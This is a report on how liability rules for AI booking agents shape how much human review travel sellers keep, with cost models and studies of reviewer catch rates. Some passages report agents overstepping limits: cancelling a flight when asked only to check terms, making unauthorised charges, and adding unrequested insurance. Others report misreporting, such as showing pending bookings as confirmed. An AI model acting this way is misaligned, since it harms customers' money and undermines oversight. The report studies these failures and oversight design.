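# How liability for the errors of AI agents affects the amount of human oversight deployers keep

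## Agent errors, deployers and the kinds of human oversight

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as booking a room or paying for a ticket, rather than only giving answers. Businesses have begun to let agents act for their customers, and agents make mistakes. Liability, the legal duty to compensate for a loss, determines whether the customer, the business, its supplier or the company that built the agent pays for those mistakes. It also affects how much the business spends beforehand on having people check the agent's work. Travel selling is a good place to study this effect because travel sellers are already legally responsible for many booking errors and refunds.

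Suppose a traveller asks a travel seller's agent for a flight to Rome on 12 June, the day before a wedding, and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for 12 July. The traveller bears the loss first, because she has paid for a ticket she can't use and still needs to get to Rome. If a late replacement costs three times the original fare, she spends four fares on a trip that should have cost one, and a refund of the wrong ticket covers only a third of her loss. Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services* (2026), a law firm's guide to contracts for such agents, makes the same point about hotel rooms and adds change fees, ground transport and incidental expenses to the possible losses.

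The airline has lost nothing, because its terms let it keep the fare. The travel seller has its commission, and loses money only if the law, its own terms or the wish to keep a customer leads it to repay the traveller. The company that built the agent is even less exposed to the loss. Stern and Greenwood (2025), in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, examined the terms on which companies supply language models to businesses that run purchasing agents. Many of those terms place a great deal of liability on the business. Some include one-way indemnities, which require the business to cover the model company's losses but not the reverse, and for certain claims there is no cap. The traveller therefore bears the loss at first. If a legal rule shifts it, it will most likely fall on the travel seller, which may have trouble passing it on.

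Each party in this chain can blame someone or something else for the error. In Morgan Lewis's sketch of the dispute, the traveller insists that "Paris" did not mean Paris, Texas. The hotel blames stale information from the booking platform, the platform blames the AI vendor, and the vendor blames its customer's configuration or an ambiguous prompt.

### Agents, deployers and developers

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the EU's AI Act does not define "agent". Their working description is a system that breaks a goal into steps, uses outside tools such as a payment system, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each, changes something in the outside world, and adjusts its plan to the results. Autonomy ranges from agents that need confirmation for every action to agents that need none. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*,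 also counts partly supervised systems as agents. This broad definition is useful here because liability may change the amount of supervision, and a definition that covered only unsupervised systems would leave out most of the question.

The deployer is the business that puts an agent to work under its own name or authority, such as the travel seller in the Rome example. The developer is the company that builds the agent or the model under it. EU law calls the developer the "provider", and Nannini and colleagues stress that the provider of a model and the provider of an agent built on it may be separate companies with separate duties. One company can also be both developer and deployer. Morgan Lewis notes that behind a single chat window, one firm may have developed the agent while another operates it, several booking platforms supply the offers, and yet another company processes the payment.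 The traveller usually sees only the deployer's name and is likely to complain to the deployer first.

### What agents could book by late 2026

Agents of this kind had reached the public by the autumn of 2026, many still in trials. Lola, an assistant backed by Booking.com, can find and book a hotel, a restaurant table, an activity, an event or a whole trip in one conversation, according to 24matins' *Booking.com lance Lola, son assistant IA pour réserver vos voyages* (2026). Meta's Muse already offered similar help with flights, hotels and events. In October Booking Holdings (2026), Booking.com's parent company, announced plans to invest $100 million in Vayo, a new company then launching in private beta, and in November TTG Italia's *Booking Holdings* described Vayo's agent as able to book an entire trip. Agoda, another booking site, began a beta of its own assistant with selected app users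 in September, TTR Weekly's *Would you trust AI to book and buy a trip?* (2026) reported. Google had begun a limited test of hotel booking by agent with users in the United States by August, according to Corry's *Google confirms Agentic hotel booking testing as Booking Holdings consolidates B2B units* (2026).

On 12 November four companies announced that an AI agent had searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a seat from an airline's live offer. They were Travelport, which connects airlines and hotels to travel agencies; Booked AI, which made the agent; Basis Theory, a card-data firm; and Mastercard (FinWave Japan, *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了*, 2026). The traveller approved the booking and the price before the agent paid. This was a demonstration, with no date for a public launch. Some airlines are resisting. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reports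 that United has banned agents from booking flights for customers.

### Agent errors and other losses

An agent error is an action by the agent that departs from what the customer asked for or was promised and causes a loss. Bad advice alone does not qualify. *AI can plan your dream event* (Konsel-Taylor, 2026) cites a survey in which one in six travellers who had used AI recommendations said the AI had sent them to a place or activity that did not exist. Such a recommendation is a serious fault, but it becomes an agent error only when the agent spends the traveller's money on it. If the agent books the wrong date and the traveller notices in time to cancel free of charge, that is a near miss, because there is no loss.

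Morgan Lewis lists several booking errors. An agent may misread an instruction, make a duplicate or incomplete reservation, fail to apply a loyalty benefit, get the taxes wrong, or change or cancel something without proper approval. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) relays users' complaints about unapproved actions by Instinct, an assistant that people connect to their credit cards and calendars. One user asked it to look up the cancellation terms of a flight, and it cancelled the flight. Another faced a $200 charge over a restaurant reservation he had not authorised. On the review site SmartCustomer, a customer reports that a travel site's AI cancelled a non-refundable $650 trip without consent. 24matins notes that agents also sometimes show a booking as confirmed while it is still pending. These accounts come from posts,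 reviews and press reports, so they show what kinds of error occur but not how often. The best-known example, a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveller flying to Rome, is an invented illustration from Morgan Lewis that 24matins passed on as a real case.

A supplier's failure can look much like an agent's error to the traveller. When an airline cancels a flight with 200 passengers, the agent that booked them did what they asked, and checking the bookings that day would not have saved the trip. The agent may still err afterwards. In a conversation for a series presented by the technology contractor Cognizant, Travelport's chief technology officer, Andrew Jordan, identified disruptions as the hardest part of servicing trips with AI (Mills, 2026, *Seeking Value*). Some passengers need new flights and others partial refunds, possibly in several currencies and under several countries'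 rules. If the agent then issues a wrong refund, that is an agent error, even though the airline caused the cancellation.

Customers also make their own mistakes. Travel Market Report's *When consumers make online booking errors who should pay and how much* describes an Ontario couple who wanted a Jamaica package with flights but booked only the hotel on Expedia. They say they cancelled within ten minutes, but the booking was non-refundable and they lost $4,183. No AI agent was involved, and the site sold them what they had selected. An agent makes it harder to tell the customer's mistakes from its own, because the customer types a sentence instead of picking a date from a calendar. If she writes "next Friday" and the agent picks the wrong one, it is unclear who made the mistake. Morgan Lewis expects providers to refuse payment when the traveller supplied wrong information or approved an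 accurate confirmation without reading it, and expects the hard cases to involve ambiguous instructions or several errors at once.

These boundaries matter for incentives as well as fairness. Checking the agent's bookings can reduce agent errors, but it can't prevent an aircraft from being grounded, and it helps with a customer's mistake only when the reviewer can tell what she meant. If a rule makes the deployer pay for all three, only the losses that checking can prevent give it a reason to check.

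### The kinds of human oversight and what they cost

Human oversight means any check people make on an agent's actions, before, during or after the action. The most thorough kind is approval before each action, where an employee compares the request with the proposed booking and releases the payment if they match. This can stop the July ticket before anyone loses anything. But it takes staff time on every booking, including those the agent got right, so the seller spends on wages much of what it hoped to save by using an agent. It also adds a delay, during which the fare may rise or the seat may be sold.

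The seller can ask the traveller to approve the booking instead. For non-refundable and other higher-risk bookings, Morgan Lewis suggests having her confirm the destination, dates, number of travellers, total price and cancellation terms. This costs the seller very little, and the traveller knows better than any employee which Friday she meant. But it only shifts the work of checking to her, and a seller that advertises a hands-free service also gives her a reason to read the screen less carefully.

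A cheaper arrangement requires human approval only for actions above a threshold of price or risk. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on agents and liability, lists approval workflows for high-risk actions among the controls that developers could build. A travel seller might have an employee review every non-refundable booking above a certain price and let the rest through. Reviewing a smaller share of bookings lowers staff costs, but the employee catches none of the errors below the threshold. Price alone is a rather poor guide for setting that threshold, because a cheap ticket for the wrong day can spoil an expensive trip.

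Sampling afterwards costs even less. An employee compares a small share of last week's bookings with the customers' requests, so the seller must have kept the chat records and transaction logs. This usually comes too late for the traveller with the July ticket, unless her booking is in the sample and the seller can still cancel it. Sampling mainly helps later customers, because if the agent keeps confusing day and month, a sample will show the pattern and the seller can correct it.

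With exception handling, people review only the cases that the agent or the customer flags. The seller has to pay for staff to be available at all hours, even when nothing goes wrong. The main weakness is that errors nobody flags go unreviewed. If an agent books the wrong month and there is no sign of a problem, it raises no exception, and the traveller may not notice until she tries to check in.

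A second automated check does part of the work of human review, though it does not count as human oversight. In the November flight demonstration, a Mastercard tool tied the traveller's approval to the transaction, and the payment would not go through if the two differed. Such a check costs money to build but probably little to run on each further booking. A deployer that responds to the threat of having to pay damages by buying good software may have done what the liability rule was meant to achieve, even if it adds no human oversight. But the tool only compares the purchase with what the traveller approved, so if she approved 12 July while thinking of June, the payment still goes through.

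### Negligence, strict liability and contract

Under negligence, a person or business pays for a loss only if it took less care than the law requires. Courts ask what a reasonably prudent party would have done and whether it could have foreseen the harm, and according to Interface they look to industry standards, research and official guidance. The injured party generally has to prove the lack of care, so the traveller would need to show, for instance, that a reasonable travel seller would have had her confirm the date. If the seller took reasonable care and the error still occurred, she bears the loss. A Canadian tribunal has already applied negligence to AI, holding Air Canada liable for a negligent misrepresentation by its website's chatbot, according to Pinsent Masons' *Air Canada chatbot case highlights AI liability risks*.

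Under strict liability, whoever the rule covers pays for the loss even if they could have done nothing more to prevent it. A travel seller that had three employees read every booking would still owe the traveller for an error they missed. Interface notes that the rule usually applies to abnormally dangerous activities, which do not include booking flights, though lawmakers can extend it. The seller still has a financial reason to check bookings, because it pays for every error it fails to catch. It may also reconsider whether to use the agent at all.

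If a seller agreed to supply a flight on 12 June and supplied one on 12 July, it has broken its contract, and the traveller generally need not prove that anyone was careless. Contract liability resembles strict liability in this respect, but the seller writes most of the contract. It may require the traveller to check every confirmation, deny the agent authority to bind it, or limit what it owes to the price of the service. Morgan Lewis thinks such terms may reduce a provider's exposure, depending on the applicable law, but will not settle every question. Some rights also apply regardless of the terms. Stern and Greenwood point to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, in force in 49 American states, under which a customer can reverse a transaction if the agent gave her no means to prevent or correct the error. Sellers cannot contract out of this provision, but they can avoid it by letting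 her review and correct the purchase first, and a customer who chooses not to do so has arguably accepted the result. Stern and Greenwood add that the effects of these rules on agents are largely untested.

Under that statute, the seller's exposure already depends on whether the customer had a chance to review and correct the purchase, even if customers catch few errors that way. A deployer that expects to pay for its agent's errors can fund checks that find them. If the law gives weight to a record of approval, the deployer can instead use nominal review, in which a person clicks "approve" and catches little but leaves evidence of care. Or the deployer may expect never to pay. Direct Message News interprets Instinct's reported valuation as a bet that vendors, card networks and users will absorb the cost of its errors. Does making the deployer pay produce review that is worth its cost, or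 only approvals kept as a defence?

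## How much review is worth paying for: the care level

The right amount of review for liability to encourage is seldom as much as possible. Economists use the term care level for what someone spends on precaution each time they do something risky. For a travel seller whose AI agent makes bookings, it is the money spent reviewing each one. More review prevents more wrong tickets, but at some point another minute of a reviewer's time costs more than the errors it prevents would have.

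### The accident model

The standard model of this trade-off goes back to Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*, and Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, developed it further. In its simplest form only the injurer can prevent the accident. Let x be the injurer's spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm the accident does. The best level of care is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

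x + p(x)h

The second term is the expected loss, so a 1% chance of losing $400 counts as a cost of $4. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, describes an accident that causes harm of 100. With no care, it happens 15% of the time, so the total cost is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10%, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care is best because its total cost is lowest, even though high care would prevent more accidents.

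The travel seller's problem has the same form. Suppose, with invented figures, that its agent makes an error in 1% of bookings and that an error costs $400 on average. An employee can either check each booking against the customer's request, which costs $1.50 and catches 60% of errors, or glance at a summary and click "approve", which costs $0.25 and catches 5%. Correcting a caught error costs nothing more.

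| Review of each booking | Cost of review | Catch rate | Total cost at a 1% error rate | Total cost at a 0.5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| Quick click | $0.25 | 5% | $4.05 | $2.15 |
| Full check | $1.50 | 60% | $3.10 | $2.30 |

At a 1% error rate the full check prevents $2.40 of the $4.00 expected loss and leaves $1.60. Adding the $1.50 for the check gives $3.10, the lowest total. At 0.5% the same check prevents only $1.20 of loss and still costs $1.50, so the seller should not review at all.

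The full check breaks even between these two rates. If e is the error rate, the full check prevents an expected loss of 0.6 × e × $400, or $240 × e, which equals its $1.50 cost when e is 0.625%. Above that rate the full check is the best choice, and below it no review is. The click doesn't cover its own cost until the error rate reaches 1.25%, and at that rate the full check brings the total down to $3.50 while the click leaves it at $5.00. The click is therefore not the best choice at any error rate, so a seller that pays for it must have a reason other than reducing errors.

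### The Hand formula, read at the margin

American lawyers call a similar calculation the Hand formula. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a federal appeals court decision about a barge in New York Harbor. The barge broke loose after men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines, then hit a tanker and sank with its cargo. Its attendant could have noticed the leak and called for help, but he had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is at fault if B is less than P times L.

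Read literally, this rule gives the wrong answer for bookings. At a 0.5% error rate, P times L is $2.00 and the full check costs $1.50, so the seller would seem careless for leaving it out. But the check would prevent only $1.20 of that $2.00 loss. The literal reading also implies that a seller with a 1% error rate should pay $0.25 for the click, because P times L is $4.00, although the click prevents just $0.20 of loss. As Weil (2023) points out in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, P has to mean the reduction in probability that the precaution brings about. Feldman and Kim (2005) make the same correction in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, with a $40 precaution that halves a 10% chance of losing $1,000. The $40 should be compared with the $50 reduction in expected loss, not the full $100.

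Even this is not enough if each level of care is compared only with doing nothing. In Shavell's example, high care costs 6 and reduces the expected loss by 7, but the last 3 spent reduce it by only 2. The travel seller could overspend in the same way by having a second employee repeat the full check. If the second employee catches 60% of what the first one missed, the second check costs $1.50 and prevents only $0.96 of loss, even though the two checks together cost $3.00 and prevent $3.36. Pandya (2025), in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, suggests comparing the cost of each additional unit of precaution with its added benefit.

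Pandya also gives a reason to judge some precautions together. In a railway example, neither spark arresters nor a water tank is worth its cost alone, but the pair is, because each makes the other more effective. The click might also work better with a second precaution. If software marked any difference between the month requested and the month booked, a glance at the summary could catch far more than 5% of errors.

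### What liability does to the seller's choice

Without liability, the seller's main reason to spend the $1.50 would have to come from competition. Shavell's 1980 article shows that sellers take proper care even without liability if customers know how risky each seller is. A traveller who knew this would pay $1.50 more to a seller that reduced her expected loss by $2.40. But she can hardly observe how a website reviews its bookings. Shavell describes restaurant customers who know the general risk of food poisoning but not the risk at any particular restaurant. Restaurants then can't charge more for taking more care, so the careless ones don't improve.

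Under strict liability, the seller bears the total costs in the table. At a 1% error rate, the seller will choose the full check, because its total of $3.10 is less than $4.00 or $4.05.

Under negligence, the result depends on how much care the court requires. A well-informed court would see that the full check is worth its cost at 1% and would treat anything less as careless. A seller that does nothing then expects to pay $4.00 per booking, and one that uses the click expects to pay $4.05. A seller that does the full check pays $1.50 and owes nothing for the errors it misses. The seller therefore chooses the full check, as it does under strict liability, but by a wider margin. Travellers bear the remaining $1.60, which affects how many bookings the seller hands to the agent but not how carefully it checks each one. Shavell (2005) notes in *Liability for Accidents* that Brown first proved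 that both rules lead to the best level of care.

A court has to establish much more under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, Shavell writes, it need only determine the loss. In a booking dispute it must also decide whether the agent made an error, which can be hard when the customer wrote something ambiguous like "next Friday". Under negligence it must also work out what the seller did, what else the seller could have done, what each kind of review costs and how many errors each would catch. A court that believed the agent's error rate was 0.5% when it was 1% would excuse a seller for leaving out a check that was worth paying for.

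These numbers are hard to establish for AI. *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022) observes that opaque decision-making makes it harder to assess the probability of harm, and *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022) adds that it may be unclear when a human supervisor should override the system. Courts don't usually do the calculation either. Pandya notes that juries usually aren't given the Hand formula as an instruction, and that Hand himself warned how hard its terms are to estimate. Strict liability leaves the calculation to the seller, which is probably better placed to do it because it has the booking records and the wage bill.

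A court can't observe some parts of care. Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. Under strict liability, a driver has reason to look as often as is worthwhile, while under negligence the driver has reason to do only what a court can take into account. For the travel seller, the parts a court can't observe are how long the reviewer looks at each booking and how tired the reviewer is by then. If the court sees only the recorded approval, it can't tell whether the reviewer checked the booking fully or just clicked to approve it.

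Mistakes by courts can lead people to take too much care or too little. Weil explains that small errors lead to too much, because a little extra precaution greatly reduces the chance of being found careless, while large errors lead to too little. In Weil's example, a $900 precaution would prevent $1,000 of expected harm, but a self-interested injurer will take it only if the chance of being held liable is above 90%. Weil's criticism of negligence mainly concerns harm to strangers. For voluntary transactions, which would include buying a flight, Weil would keep a negligence test based on the Hand formula rather than use strict liability.

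### Checking only the risky bookings

So far the seller has had to treat all bookings alike, which wastes money. The full check is worth its cost on any booking with an expected loss above $2.50, since 60% of $2.50 is $1.50. If an error would ruin a $5,000 honeymoon, an error rate of 0.05% justifies the check. If an error on a hotel room would cost $60, the rate has to be above 4%.

Suppose a fifth of the bookings are risky, perhaps because they involve several cities or a vaguely worded date, and the agent gets 3% of them wrong. It gets 0.5% of the others wrong, so the overall error rate is still 1%. If the seller checks only the risky fifth, it spends an average of $0.30 per booking on review and has an expected loss of $2.56. The total is $2.86, less than the $3.10 for checking everything or the $4.00 for checking nothing.

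Selective review can be worthwhile even when checking every booking is not. If both error rates halve, the overall rate is 0.5%, and the total cost in the table is $2.00 with no review and $2.30 with full review. Checking only the risky fifth reduces the total to $1.58.

These results depend on the seller knowing which bookings are risky. If it picked the fifth to check at random, the total at the 1% rate would be $3.82, much worse than checking everything. Sorting bookings by risk also costs money, and at the 1% rate it must cost less than $0.24 per booking for selective checking to beat checking them all.

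Hand's opinion gives some support to matching care to risk. He wrote that the danger from a loose barge varies "with the place and time" and is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour. The court therefore required an attendant on board during daylight working hours, when barges were constantly moving in and out, and left open whether one was needed at night. In practice, the care required follows risk less closely. Weil notes that the formula, taken literally, would require more precaution from drivers of heavy cars than from drivers of small ones, but that custom, intuition and statutes set much the same standard for both. If a court similarly expected the same check on every booking, the seller would check too many. Under strict liability, the seller could choose which bookings to check and would keep the savings.

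### The traveller's own care

Some errors are easier for the traveller to catch, because she knows when the wedding is. Suppose that reading the confirmation takes $0.20 worth of her time and catches a quarter of the errors that reach her, in time to correct them for free. At a 1% error rate, the total cost is $3.20 if only she reads the confirmation, $3.10 if only the seller does its full check, and $2.90 if both do, so both should take care.

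Under strict liability alone, the traveller has no reason to spend $0.20 on reading, because the seller will make good whatever she loses. The usual remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, also called contributory fault, which frees the seller from liability if the traveller took less care than she should have. She then bears an expected loss of $1.60 if she doesn't read. If she does, she spends $0.20 and the seller pays for any error she misses. Because the seller remains liable to travellers who read, it still prefers the full check, at $2.70 per booking, to paying $3.00 in damages.

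A negligence rule also leads both parties to take care, even without the defence. A seller that does the full check owes nothing, so the traveller bears any remaining loss and reads the confirmation to reduce it. Under a comparative negligence rule, two careless parties share the loss according to how far each fell short of due care, and in Shavell's analysis this also leads both to take care.

In *Carroll Towing*, Hand applied the formula to the claimant's own care. The barge owner recovered all of the damages for the collision but only two-thirds of those for the sinking, because an attendant on board could have prevented the sinking. A traveller who never opened her confirmation is in a similar position, since she did not cause the error but could have stopped it from becoming expensive.

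The defence makes strict liability less simple to apply. To decide how carefully the traveller should have read, a court generally needs to know what the seller's checks could catch, because the best level of care for one party depends on what the other can do. Feldman and Kim show what can go wrong if a court instead takes each party's actual behaviour as given. In their example, an injurer can eliminate a $100 expected loss for $60, while the victim can halve it for $40. The cheapest option is for the injurer alone to act. But once the victim has spent $40, only $50 of expected loss remains, and a court would excuse the injurer for not spending $60 to remove it. The total cost is then $90, the victim's $40 plus the remaining $50 loss, instead of $60. A travel seller might similarly give its customers a weak check and then argue that its own would add little. With the figures above, that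 argument fails because the full check still prevents $1.80 of loss for travellers who read.

### Better agents and less review

At a 1% error rate with the full check, four bookings in every thousand reach the traveller with an error. If the agent improves to 0.5% and the seller stops checking, the number rises to five. Total cost falls from $3.10 to $2.00 per booking, so this is an improvement by the model's standard, even though more travellers get the wrong ticket. A seller that cuts its review staff after an upgrade may therefore be responding to liability as it should. Under strict liability it would compensate all five travellers. Under negligence it would compensate none of them, since a well-informed court would agree that the check was no longer worth its cost. A real court is unlikely to be so lenient with a seller that checked nothing.

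The share of errors that reviewers catch matters as much as the agent's error rate, and the cost of a check matters too. If better software cut the cost of a full check to $0.75, the break-even error rate would fall to about 0.31%, so human review would remain worthwhile at lower error rates. If reviewers caught only 30% of errors, the break-even rate would rise to 1.25%, and the seller in the example should give up the full check even with its present agent.

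The seller also has to find out whether its agent has improved. In a sample of 1,000 bookings, an error rate of 1% means about ten errors and a rate of 0.5% about five, a difference that can easily arise by chance. Once the seller stops checking, it learns about errors mainly from complaints. It may therefore be worth reviewing a sample even after the full check has stopped paying for itself, to learn whether the error rate is still low.

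### Large losses and losses that money can't repair

An average loss of $400 can include some much larger losses. In *Tort-Related Risk Costs and the Hand Formula for Negligence*, Markovits objects that the standard formula counts only the average loss and leaves out how much losses can vary, although people dislike bearing risk. Insurance partly answers this objection, and a large seller can also spread its losses over many bookings. But spreading losses works well only when errors are independent. If a software update makes the agent swap day and month, thousands of bookings may go wrong in the same week.

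Excluding large losses from damages causes a different problem. Suppose 98% of errors cost $200 and 2% cost $10,200, which still averages $400. If damages are capped at $200 per error, the full check saves the seller only $1.20 per booking in damages at a 1% error rate, so the seller will drop a check that prevents $2.40 of real loss. Shavell shows that ceilings on damages, and rules that exclude very unlikely losses, generally lead to too little care. Awarding the average of $400 for every error would give the seller the right incentive without requiring the court to measure each loss exactly.

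The harm from missing a wedding is harder to put a figure on. The model can still include it, because it doesn't limit harm to money and Shavell defines well-being to include anything a person cares about. For losses that are hard to estimate, Shavell thinks a rough figure may be better than leaving them out. At an error rate of 0.5%, the full check becomes worthwhile once the average loss exceeds $500, so adding a little over $100 per error for disappointment and stress would be enough to justify it. When money can't fully compensate the traveller, she also has her own reason to read the confirmation, even under strict liability.

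*The Disaggregated Hand Formula* raises a more basic doubt about whether burdens and losses that fall on different people should be added together at all. At a 0.5% error rate, a full check of 1,000 bookings costs $1,500 and saves three travellers $400 each. The check costs $300 more than it saves, but one could reasonably think that $400 to one person matters more than $1.50 to each of several hundred. The objection is strongest under negligence, where the three travellers would bear the loss themselves. Under strict liability they would get their $400 back, so the objection would mostly concern whatever the payment can't replace.

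## What human reviewers catch

The 60% catch rate in the example is an assumption. At a 1% error rate, the expected loss is $4.00 per booking, so the full check has to catch at least 37.5% of the agent's errors to recover its $1.50 cost. If the agent improves to a 0.5% error rate, the expected loss halves and the check has to catch at least 75%. Reviewers would therefore need to catch a larger share of errors as the agent improves, even though they tend to miss more of them when errors are rare.

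### Automation bias and rare errors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and to discount information that contradicts it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* separates errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. A reviewer who approves the July ticket because the agent's summary describes it as matching the request makes an error of commission. It would be an error of omission if the reviewer never saw the ticket because they opened only the bookings that software flagged.

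The worry is much older than AI agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) cites Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work makes people supervisors while giving them less of the experience they need to step in. An employee who no longer makes bookings by hand may similarly forget which fares can't be changed.

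Reviewers also often lose vigilance over time, meaning their focus slips during long periods in which little requires a response. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* links such lapses to threats missed at security screenings. People who expect few errors are more inclined to answer that there isn't one. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images were cancerous, the students missed 51% of those on average, although they knew the proportion in advance. A majority vote of seven students did even worse, because the average student was wrong about cancerous cells more often than right. A second employee who repeats the full check may likewise miss many of the errors the first missed, and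 would then prevent less than the $0.96 of loss calculated earlier.

As an agent improves, reviewers can catch a smaller share of its errors, because they become less attentive when errors are rare and defer more to an agent they trust. Even a reviewer who stayed attentive and did not defer would catch a smaller share. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who looks for a defect in an AI's draft and stops when further checking would take more time than it is expected to save. In Lijo's example, a defect takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, but wastes 600 minutes if nobody finds it. If 10% of drafts are defective, the worker checks for about 12 minutes and catches about 92% of defects. At 2%, the worker checks for about four minutes and catches 58%, and at 1%, for less than a minute and catches 15%. In all three cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with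 a defect. If the agent's error rate is below that level, checking takes more time than it saves.

In this model, it is sensible for a worker to let the catch rate fall as the agent improves, but harmful if the worker thinks the agent is better than it is. A worker who underestimates a high error rate tenfold saves about 12 minutes on each draft, but the total loss rises by 33.5 minutes once the extra defects are counted. The seller saves on wages straight away, while the defects turn up later and the traveller may bear the loss.

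### Four experiments

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how people supervise an AI agent on tasks similar to selling travel. In August 2026, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including a trip to the airport. The user had not asked for seven of the actions, such as adding $12 travel insurance or buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and took about eight seconds per action. About a third of them let the agent buy the insurance, and about a third let it buy the lounge pass.

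That is almost exactly the catch rate in the example, but the task was easier in two ways. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, which gave participants good reason to stay alert, and an unrequested lounge pass is easier to spot than a ticket for the wrong month. However, some participants may have noticed the lounge pass and approved it because they liked the idea, so 59.6% may understate how much they noticed.

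Catch rates were far lower in a test with a single planted error per session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent and approved its commands. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which matches the catch rate assumed for the quick click. If a full check caught 13.6% of booking errors, it would cost $1.50 and prevent $0.54 of loss.

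Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk. Willison (2026), a software blogger, was convinced by the case against constant approval but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claim that the automated check resists malicious instructions.

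Dissanayake and colleagues gave reviewers much more time. Thirty-six people with at least basic programming skills each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%, which would barely justify the cost of the full check. They did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but they produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35, and they misread it in five of those. Among participants who missed a defect, 79% rated their confidence in their work at four or five out of five.

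The catch rate in that study rose from 28% in the first round of tasks to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. They didn't check more often, but they targeted their checks better. Practice may explain part of the gain, since everyone saw the results and there was no comparison group. A visible failure also seemed to help briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This contrast is weak evidence because the last group had only six people.

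Even experts can fail to notice that an AI has become less accurate. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year students, classify heart sounds with help from an AI. The researchers told them it was 96% accurate and then reduced its accuracy in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' own accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Only 12.5% mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. This suggests that if a seller's agent starts swapping day and month after an update, reviewers may accept the new errors without realising that anything has changed.

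It is uncertain how far these results apply to a seller's own staff. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies use artificial tasks. A *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, and all four used experts on tasks that fitted their work. People with a stake in the result may try harder. But a travel seller's reviewers would see errors much less often than most of these participants did, and would work whole shifts rather than an hour.

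### What approval records show

Developers of agents have much larger records of real use, mostly from programming. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of its coding agent's requests for permission, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with approval switched off. Its earlier paper, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that newer users use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

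These records don't show whether anyone read the requests. In a small survey reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 agent users said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or time pressure rather than growing trust.

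The approval rate is a poor measure of how carefully users review an agent's bookings. If the agent has a 1% error rate, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of its bookings, one who catches 60% of errors approves 99.4%, and one who never reads them approves 100%. Perfect review and no review therefore differ by only one percentage point, and a high approval rate may mean either a good agent or an inattentive user. False alarms make the rate even less informative, because a careless reviewer who rejects 1% of bookings at random has the same approval rate as the perfect one.

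Comparisons within the records are somewhat more useful. Anthropic's users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, which shows that many of them read the plans. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it contains an error. More interruptions could likewise mean closer attention, harder tasks or an agent that goes wrong more often. The seller can't calculate a catch rate without knowing how many errors there were.

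### What raises the catch rate, and what it costs

More time probably helps reviewers catch errors. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though repairing the defect accounts for some of the difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's mistake when correcting it took extra effort. But doubling the length of the seller's full check would cost another $1.50 per booking, and even a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 100% would prevent only another $1.60 of loss.

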